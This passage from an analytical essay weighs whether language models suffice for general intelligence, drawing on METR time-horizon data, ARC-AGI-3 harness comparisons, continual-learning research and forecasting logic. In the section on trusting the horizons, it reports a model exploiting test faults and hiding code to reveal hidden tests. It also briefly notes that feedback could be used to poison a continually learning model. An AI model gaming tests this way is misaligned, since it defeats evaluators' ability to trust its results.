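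The gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons is wider than random slips alone would produce. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was 18%. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, where more attempts wouldn't have helped.

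Time horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 on METR's later set of tasks, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, which is consistent with the view that agents can complete longer tasks if they correct their errors.

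### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026), so little data constrains the fitted curve in that range. Even for Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored such cheating, and METR didn't consider any of these values reliable.

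The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

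These results also come from unusually tidy work. In METR's tasks, a program can score the answer and the agent doesn't have to deal with other people or agents. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of such differences from real work, the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR itself notes that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake. This matters for compounding errors because agents get more chances to recover than they would in many real jobs.

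METR published harder tests on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

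### ARC-AGI-3

METR's tasks mostly use skills that are common in a model's training data. The ARC Prize organisation built its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to avoid this. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does, build a model of the rules, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. These abilities are close to the world models and planning that Hassabis asked for.

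The games require only basic knowledge that ordinary people have, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize also scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed it, so a program that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins. On this measure, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

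ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to decide what to carry forward in visible notes. The other, the provider adapter, used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compact the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public.

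| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness. On games both harnesses solved, the adapter used about half as many tokens.

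Astra's efficiency suggests that it understood the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. In the standard harness, its notes contained a shorthand for where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Nobody had given Astra this notation, which ARC Prize describes as a symbolic world model.

In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, extended it to handle combat and moving patrols, and wrote a second program to check its predictions against what happened. It also wrote search algorithms and planners for other games as it needed them. Unlike the language model in *Code World Models*, Astra wrote the search code as well as the rules.

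This is a mixed result for the narrow claim. Astra built and used explicit search, but it scored almost perfectly even without a code tool. The games are also short, since ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. Players must learn unfamiliar rules over hundreds of moves, but the rules are fixed and the goals are closed-ended. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

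### Does the gain belong to the model or the scaffold?

OpenAI had already investigated why the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, keeping only a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn.

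OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but the change gave Sol no information about the games and no new way to choose a move.

The same explanation may fit Astra's results. In the standard harness, more reasoning helped Astra a lot, perhaps because it had to reconstruct so much before each move. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

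That comparison fits poorly with the middle claim's emphasis on deliberation. But turning reasoning off doesn't undo the training, and Astra could still learn from the growing record of the game. Astra is also unusually capable without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks from METR's and estimates that Astra can directly answer about half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

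The Next Web's title overstates the harness's effect. Changing the model while keeping the same type of harness makes a larger difference.

| Model | Without retained reasoning | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, non-public games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two rows use different games, so only the large differences are informative. Better context management added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added about 50 points in the first column and 60 in the second. On the same non-public games, Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness and Astra 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The widely repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% combines the change of model with the change in context management.

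Astra's 99.9% can't be divided into a share for the model and a share for the scaffold, because each makes the other more useful. The adapter returns the model's earlier thoughts to it, and these are more useful when the model has understood the game. OpenAI trained its models to work with their past reasoning available, so Astra wasn't trained for the conditions in the standard harness.

ARC Prize reasonably argues for keeping the standard harness anyway. The harness supplies everything a player needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to remember. By that criterion, Astra still depended on its developer's software.

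### Research work inside AI companies

Companies' own research is a harder test than either benchmark, because the tasks are part of larger projects and the instructions are often incomplete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that agents' success rate at this work without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

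In OpenAI's data for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An intervention can correct a wrong assumption before it causes errors in later steps, so counting these tasks as successes overstates what the agent could do by itself.

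Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded by themselves on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Monitoring a training run can take hours but require few decisions, which is another reason not to treat a task's length as a measure of planning.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate agents' 80% horizon on real work, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. Naam calculates that projections from benchmark scores overestimate real performance by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at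 Google.

Part of that gap comes from the people used for comparison. METR times contractors who are new to a project, while the companies estimate times for their own staff, who may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten would leave a factor of three or four. The rest could reflect messier work or how each company defines a task and judges success.

Other tests suggest that agents make poor use of extra time and money. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised method of training a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that human contributors spent around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, much of it on ideas that failed. The best model was a better investment than a person only for budgets up to about $3,300.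 Astra is newer than both models and might do better.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from Epoch. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Agents can still speed up a long project if people direct it. METR spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff said AI mainly assisted researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

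### From days to years

Hassabis's example of long-term planning, a four-year degree, is about 8,000 hours of full-time work. That is 500 times the 16-hour horizon of Mythos Preview, or nine doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, the recent pace that Newsroom America gives, it would reach 8,000 hours in three years, around 2029. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take just over five years.

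The first of those dates is close to Hassabis's forecast for AGI, but the calculation depends on a trend in tidy software tasks continuing far beyond what METR has measured. It also requires only 50% reliability. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes at 80% reliability would require 15 doublings, and he finds that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than performance on the benchmark.

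A long horizon doesn't necessarily require a long plan. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, in which each repair exposes new problems. An agent can do this by planning a few steps, seeing what happens and planning again, if it remembers what it has tried. A student choosing a degree, by contrast, gets little useful feedback for years and can't easily start again. An agent could therefore reach a horizon of several weeks and still lack the ability Hassabis described.

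The evidence so far fits his distinction between short and long spans, though "short" now covers much more than it did in 2024. Agents often complete well-defined tasks that would take a person several hours, and sometimes ones that would take a day or two. Neither METR's tasks nor OpenAI's research tasks take close to a year, so they can't show whether models would fail at plans that long. A better test would use tasks in which early choices pay off much later and trial and error takes a lot of time or money.

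### Is the scaffold the addition that the camp predicted?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks much of the recent growth in horizons probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than larger models. He sees this as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. If he is right, the scaffold adds something real and the language model alone was insufficient, as Hassabis and Legg predicted.

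Marcus's argument is strongest for tools that do something the network does unreliably. Running a test suite determines whether code passes those tests, and Lean determines whether a formal proof is valid. A system that needs such a verifier to recognise its own mistakes relies on more than its network. But people also use calculators and test suites, and nobody concludes that human intelligence is therefore insufficient.

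The basic loop is much weaker support for the camp, because copying text into a model's input and running the commands it writes involves no planning, search or learned model of the world. Sol and Astra show how much the result depends on the network inside a similar loop. When a scaffold does contain a planner, the model may have written it, as Astra did for the maze game. The narrow claim could then be right that a general intelligence needs to use a planner but wrong that researchers have to build it.

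Context management falls between these cases. It's ordinary software, but it made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, and in January 2026 Hassabis had listed better use of the context window among the missing abilities. The result supports his diagnosis, but not the idea that the fix requires a breakthrough, since OpenAI got most of the improvement for Sol by changing two settings.

Legg's test for AGI doesn't require deciding where the model ends, because his examiners could test the whole system, including the scaffold. That boundary matters only for judging whether the claim that language models are not sufficient was right. If the scaffold counts as part of the model, ARC-AGI-3 no longer shows something language models can't do alone. If it doesn't, Astra falls well short at 62.7%, and even that score came from a harness that carried its notes from one move to the next.

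ARC Prize plans to publish scores from both harnesses for future models. If the gap closes as models improve, the provider's software was compensating for a temporary weakness. A gap that persists in much stronger models would be better evidence that the network lacks something.

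## Are memory, continual learning and consistency still missing?

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply when software preserved its earlier reasoning, but each game takes only a few hundred moves. People who start a new job, by contrast, remember what they learn there for years and get better at the work. Legg's 2023 diagnosis helps explain why language models don't do the same.

He told Patel that the models learn instantly from their context window and slowly from training, but lack "something in the middle", namely episodic memory.

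If a user mentions on Monday that a client has moved to Leeds, the assistant can use this fact for the rest of the conversation. It can't use the fact in a new conversation on Tuesday unless some software saved it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

Legg expected the solution to be a new architecture, though he acknowledged that a single system might conceivably handle both fast and slow learning. Continual learning also requires more than episodic memory, which would let an assistant store facts such as a client's address. The assistant would also have to improve its skills, for example by working out how the client likes reports written and then writing better reports for everyone.

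### Why not just keep training the model?

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep adjusting a model's weights after release. The oldest known problem with this is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what the model learned earlier. Researchers had demonstrated it in small networks by 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts delivery times as

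$$\text{days}=w_1+w_2\times\text{city}$$

where "city" is 1 for a city address and 0 for a rural one. With $w_1=4$ and $w_2=-2$, it correctly predicts four days for rural parcels and two for city ones. Then a bridge closes, and rural deliveries start to take six days. If the model trains only on the new rural parcels, $w_2$ has no effect on its errors, so training raises $w_1$ to 6 and leaves $w_2$ alone. The model now predicts four days for the city, where nothing has changed.

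Weights of 6 and −4 would have been right for both city and rural parcels, but training on rural parcels alone could not have shown that $w_2$ had to change. Mixing in some old city parcels would have solved the problem. But a large language model uses the same weights for a huge number of skills, and its developer can't include examples of all of them in every small update.

Continual learning faces other obstacles besides forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated whenever users gave it feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that developers now freeze a model before evaluating and releasing it, whereas a model that keeps learning drifts away from the version they evaluated. It is also unclear whose experience a model should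 learn from. If all users share one set of weights, one company's secrets could end up in the answers another company gets, but a separate set for each user would be expensive.

No developer is publicly known to have deployed a frontier model that updates its own weights as people use it. A company can train its next model on past conversations, but it does so in large batches before release. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's Personal Intelligence feature, launched in January 2026, was "the first baby steps" towards a model that learns about its user. Products such as Claude Cowork and Codex can save memories and reusable skills, but they store them outside the model's weights.

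### How the remedies differ

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey from August 2026, classifies methods by when learning happens, where the result is stored and what drives the update. Where the result is stored largely determines what persists after a session ends.

| Remedy | What persists after a session | Can skills improve as well as facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Nothing, unless software saves the text and loads it again | Yes, while the examples remain in the input |
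| Retrieval from a store | The documents or past conversations | Mainly facts, though the store can include worked examples |
| Written notes | The notes | Yes, if the model writes down the right lesson |
| Fine-tuning on experience | The changed weights | Yes, with a risk of forgetting |
| Architectures that learn while running | Depends on the design; some reset for every input | In principle |

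*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three remedies on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer exploratory queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

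The team ran each system with and without its accumulated experience, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score with experience}-\text{score without}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 7.8% with notes, and 20.2% with a retrieval system called Mem0.

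These were the leading models of spring 2026, and newer ones may write better notes. The notes did have one advantage, in that Sonnet with notes was the best at carrying useful knowledge into a changed environment. Full histories helped more with adapting to new information. Many systems kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, got better results from notes. Their agents attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Over the four attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 39.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it could only search the documents. With Mistral Large, an open model, corrections raised the success rate to 2.6 times the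 baseline. Only telling the agent whether it had succeeded raised the rate to 1.6 times the baseline.

However, the agents were repeating requests whose solutions they had already received. Much of the improvement could therefore come from remembering answers rather than getting better at banking. The researchers also work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their most interesting result is that one model could use another's notes, whereas changes to one model's weights can't usually be copied into a different model. Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points with Mistral's.

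### Changing the weights

Researchers have several ways to fine-tune a model on new experience. In one, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads new material, writes its own training examples from it and chooses some of the training settings. Reinforcement learning then rewards the choices that lead to better performance after the update. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, this method beat several alternatives at absorbing a passage of text and at learning a new skill from a few examples.

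*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, from January 2026, uses a model as its own teacher. The teacher has an expert's demonstration in its context, and the student, the same model without the demonstration, learns to respond as the teacher would. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text it would not have written itself, whereas here the student learns from its own attempts. The paper claims that this lets a model learn new tasks without losing old abilities.

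A Berkeley-led comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), found that the best method depends on what has changed. It tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved financial accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only a version of self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

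Self-distillation did much worse when the model had to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. The model's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, much like the city deliveries in the example above. This version used the model's previous state as the teacher, so the original method may not have the same problem. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, taught the model the changed facts without the same damage. But when trained with GRPO to predict share prices from company reports, where lucky guesses were often rewarded, the model got worse at the task.

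Google's Titans, introduced around the beginning of 2025, comes closer to the new architecture Legg expected. It adds a small memory network $M$ that goes on learning as the model reads. Leaving out a term that carries momentum from earlier updates, each new piece of text $x_t$ changes the memory as follows:

$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};x_t)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicts the new material, so surprising text changes the memory much more than predictable text does. $\theta_t$ sets the speed of learning, and $\alpha_t$ lets old material fade. Google's later Nested Learning work extends this idea by having different parts of a model learn at different speeds, including several between those of working memory and slow training.

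A model that learns while running doesn't necessarily keep what it learns. Titans builds a memory of the text it is currently reading, so someone would still have to save that memory and decide which conversations should share it. In-place TTT, a related method in the Berkeley comparison, adjusts its weights for each input and then resets them. It preserved old knowledge but learned little, as one would expect given the resets. Google tested Titans and Nested Learning on models far smaller than its commercial ones, so the results don't show how well either would work in a frontier model.

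### Tests of learning on the job

The clearest test of current models uses games that nobody has played before. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Agents with frozen weights played each game five or ten times and could keep records between attempts. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

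| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

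The last row is the control, in which Opus 5 had no memory and didn't improve. So the agents' progress must have come from what they kept in memory, even though their weights never changed.

The students' narrow win at the top of the table overstates how well people generally do, because it uses the best result from more than 20 students separately for each game. Opus 5.5 and Astra both had higher best scores than the top five students, and the average for all the students must be lower than the top five's. The best agents already learn these games well enough to meet Legg's standard, which is based on what people can typically do, but they still fall slightly short of Hassabis's, which includes the best human performance.

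The best students were more willing to experiment. After doing worse in one attempt, the top three set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Agents often settled for a strategy that partly worked, and their notes could make this worse. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried one combination, which failed, and then wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. It could have reconsidered if it had had the raw record. Raw records beat the other dedicated memory methods with the model Kimi K3, but Opus 5 reached a higher best score with the method that had produced the bad gem rule than with raw records.

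*Continual Learning Exam* is more like a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same role. In one task, an agent at a chip company compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the older version, reviews its security and writes a notice for customers. It must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of assignments. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 tasks.

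These low scores are weak evidence about learning. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are 27 on average, so an agent with an independent 97.5% chance of meeting each one would pass only about half the time. Assignments that an agent never reaches also count as failures. The exam has no run in which agents lose their notes between tasks, and *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require one. It didn't test Astra or Opus 5.5.

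### Jagged ability and consistency

An agent with perfect memory could still be "jagged", Hassabis's word for a system that fails when someone rewords an easy question. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that in February 2026 he contrasted such errors with gold-medal results in mathematics. "Jagged" can also mean much better at some subjects than others, but people are uneven in that way too, so sensitivity to wording is the more revealing weakness.

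Two models with the same average score can differ in how consistent they are. Suppose both are right 90% of the time. The first answers 90% of problems correctly in every wording and always fails the rest. The second has a 90% chance of answering each wording of every problem correctly, independently of the other wordings. If a test gives credit only for getting all four wordings of a problem right, the first still scores 90%, but the second scores $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

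In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on altered school maths problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. Adding one sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. This result is now out of date, since it mostly concerned models without reasoning training. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many of the disguised planning tasks as of the standard ones, which suggests the problem has shrunk considerably since then.

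Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. In some of their games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the underlying rule stayed the same. They compared how many points agents gained per attempt with and without these changes.

| Model, in OpenCode | Same game each time | Changed surface details | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 | −14% |
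| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 | −21% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 | −48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 | −52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 | −54% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 | +13% |

Some of the weaker agents remembered what had worked without understanding why, and kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 went back to testing each boss's preferences.

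Models from 2026 therefore still have the problem, though to very different degrees. It also depends on the harness, since Sol learned slightly faster with the changes when it ran in Codex. With only three trials per game, small differences in the table could be due to chance. The test measures how well learning transfers, which is related to Hassabis's complaint about rephrased questions but isn't quite the same.

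### Are a long context and good notes enough?

Some people think continual learning needs no breakthrough. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that ordinary improvements in note-taking and long contexts will make it quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It argues that a model already has to write notes whenever it fills its context window and replaces old text with a summary. Laboratories train models to do this well, so better long-term memory should follow from work they are already doing.

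The game results support this view, because agents with frozen weights learned unfamiliar rules from a few attempts, whereas fine-tuning usually needs many more examples. People can also easily inspect, correct and delete notes.

The first of the camp's two replies is about quantity. Hassabis estimates that a million tokens hold about 20 minutes of live video, so an eight-hour working day would fill 24 context windows of that size. An agent that can't keep everything has to decide what to save before it knows what will matter, and the results from *Continual Learning Bench* show how much it can lose.

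The second reply is that reading about a skill is different from having it. Hassabis wants experience to change the model itself, and he told Kantrowitz that learning is almost a defining feature of general intelligence. He may have in mind something like AlphaGo Zero, whose training built the results of its searches into the network. A program that kept those results only as notes would have had to find and interpret the right ones at every move. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that changing the weights could let a model form new abstractions.

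But AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, and a year in an office provides far less practice at any one task. Notes are better for remembering rare events, and weights are better for skills the agent uses constantly. This resembles the division Legg saw between the hippocampus and the cortex, except that a text file can replace the hippocampus as the fast memory.

### Does the gap support the camp?

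Legg and Hassabis were right that memory would remain a problem. The network inside a frontier model still can't form lasting memories, and the software around it only partly makes up for this. But memory is neither search nor planning, so this gap supports only the broad claim that AGI needs something beyond pretraining. The gap fits Silver and Sutton's view at least as well as the planning-and-search view, because their proposal centres on learning from experience.

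Legg's prediction that the remedy would be architectural has not been confirmed. So far, the memory that works best in frontier models consists of saved text and ordinary software. A deployed model that updated its weights from use, and clearly outperformed the same model using good notes, would be strong evidence for his view.

Consistency has a closer connection to search, since comparing several attempts can catch an occasional slip, as voting did for R1 in mathematics.

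Memory doesn't remove the need for planning either. In one of Li and colleagues' games, an innkeeper has to put each guest in a room that breaks none of that guest's taboos. Opus 5 had learned the taboos and could state them, but it gave each arrival any room that was safe at that moment, until no safe room was left for a later guest. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Remembering the failure made up for the lack of foresight, but only because the agent could play again.

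## Can a "necessary but not sufficient" forecast be shown wrong?

Hassabis's 2024 phrase combined two claims. The claim that language models are necessary is wrong if someone builds a general intelligence without one, and the claim that they are not sufficient is wrong only if a language model alone turns out to be generally intelligent.

Both tests also need an agreed definition of AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that the term is under-defined and he wished people could agree that the field had already "whooshed by" it. If Altman is right, existing systems qualify as AGI, and the claim that language models are insufficient may be wrong. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term.

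### An AGI without a language model

Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and LeCun's AMI Labs could each refute the claim that language models are necessary. But Hassabis has made the claim harder to refute by broadening it. In January 2026 he said the final system would need "large foundation models", and a large network trained mostly on video, as LeCun plans, would probably count as one. LeCun could then succeed without Hassabis being wrong. A stricter version would say that the first AGI will contain a network pretrained on a large share of human writing. Outsiders could check this if the developer described its training data.

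Limiting the forecast to the first AGI also makes it easier to test. A claim about every possible AGI could be proved wrong at any time, even in 2060, and no number of successes with language models would prove it right. Hassabis's original claim was about the most plausible route to AGI, so the first AGI should settle it.

He has nearly given a date by which he could be shown wrong. In his April 2026 interview with Y Combinator, he said he couldn't imagine researchers realising "in a couple of years" that pretraining, human feedback and chain of thought had been a dead end. If the leading laboratories abandoned those methods by the spring of 2028, he would be wrong whether or not anyone had built an AGI.

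### An AGI from a language model alone

The verdict on the insufficiency claim depends on which system gets there and on what "alone" means.

| What turns out to be an AGI | "Alone" means the pretrained network | "Alone" includes reasoning training | "Alone" also includes a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretrained network answering directly | Claim wrong | Claim wrong | Claim wrong |
| A network with reasoning training | Claim right | Claim wrong | Claim wrong |
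| The same network in an agent scaffold | Claim right | Claim right | Claim wrong |
| A network with a separately built planner | Claim right | Claim right | Claim right |

Only the first and last rows give a clear result. Companies are mostly building the kinds of systems in the middle two rows, so both sides could well claim to have been right when an AGI arrives.

The insufficiency claim can't be shown wrong until a language model reaches AGI on its own, and a year without AGI does little to support it, because the scaling view also expected a wait. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he didn't believe the field was "basically at AGI". The claim will gain much support only if the dates that scaling's supporters gave for AGI pass without it.

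Hassabis's hedging makes his forecast harder to show wrong. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so his even odds on whether a big idea is missing can't count for or against him. He took more of a risk when he added that he didn't think more than one or two were missing. That would be wrong if AGI needed three, though someone would have to decide which advances were big ideas and which were what he called "incremental innovation".

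### One observation against each claim

The three readings of "insufficient" need separate tests:

- Narrow claim (AGI needs explicit search over a world model): an AGI plans and completes year-long projects entirely in its chain of thought. Its published design contains no tree search or separate planner, and it doesn't write a planner for itself.
- Middle claim (AGI needs trained deliberation): a model that has never had reasoning training meets the AGI standard while answering directly.
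- Broad claim (AGI needs something beyond pretraining): a network straight out of pretraining meets the standard.

The leading companies don't publish enough about their models for anyone to run the first test. Astra wouldn't qualify for the second test even with its written reasoning turned off, because OpenAI had already trained it to reason. Nobody has a commercial reason to run the third, because a developer with a network that good would train it further before releasing it. So the broad claim will probably survive because nobody will have tested it.

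Researchers could gather evidence about the narrow claim without waiting for an AGI by repeating the fair test of tree search against a longer chain of thought on each new generation of models. If the advantage of tree search kept shrinking, the narrow claim would become less and less likely.

### How far should reasoning models move the odds?

The success of reasoning models is evidence for the planning-and-search view only to the extent that this view made it more likely than its rivals did. Let $C$ be the camp's view, $S$ the scaling view and $E$ the evidence. Bayes' rule gives

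$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the method. Suppose the probability that reinforcement learning would produce strong reasoning models was 0.9 on the camp's view and 0.5 on the scaling view. Its success then multiplies the odds in favour of the camp's view by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. This is a modest shift for the most important advance of the period. Someone who began with even odds would now give the camp's view a probability of about 64%, and someone who began at 20% would give it 31%.

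Amodei would dispute the 0.5. His list of things to scale has included a reinforcement learning objective since 2017, so he could claim 0.9 too, which would leave the odds unchanged. But Patel pointed out to him that the well-known public trends of three years earlier were about pretraining. Neither side wrote down a probability before o1 appeared, so each can now choose one that favors its own view.

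R1 matched o1 in mathematics without a search tree, which is a separate piece of evidence. We can work out how it affects the three claims by dividing the possibilities into four that don't overlap, again with assumed numbers.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of seeing no tree | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs explicit search | 30% | 0.3 | 14% |
| AGI needs deliberation, but not explicit search | 40% | 0.8 | 49% |
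| AGI needs something else beyond pretraining, but not deliberation | 20% | 0.8 | 25% |
| AGI needs only pretraining | 10% | 0.8 | 12% |

The narrow claim covers only the first row, and its probability falls from 30% to 14%. The middle claim covers the first two rows and falls from 70% to 63%. The broad claim covers the first three and falls from 90% to 88%. The two wider claims become less likely only because they include the first row.

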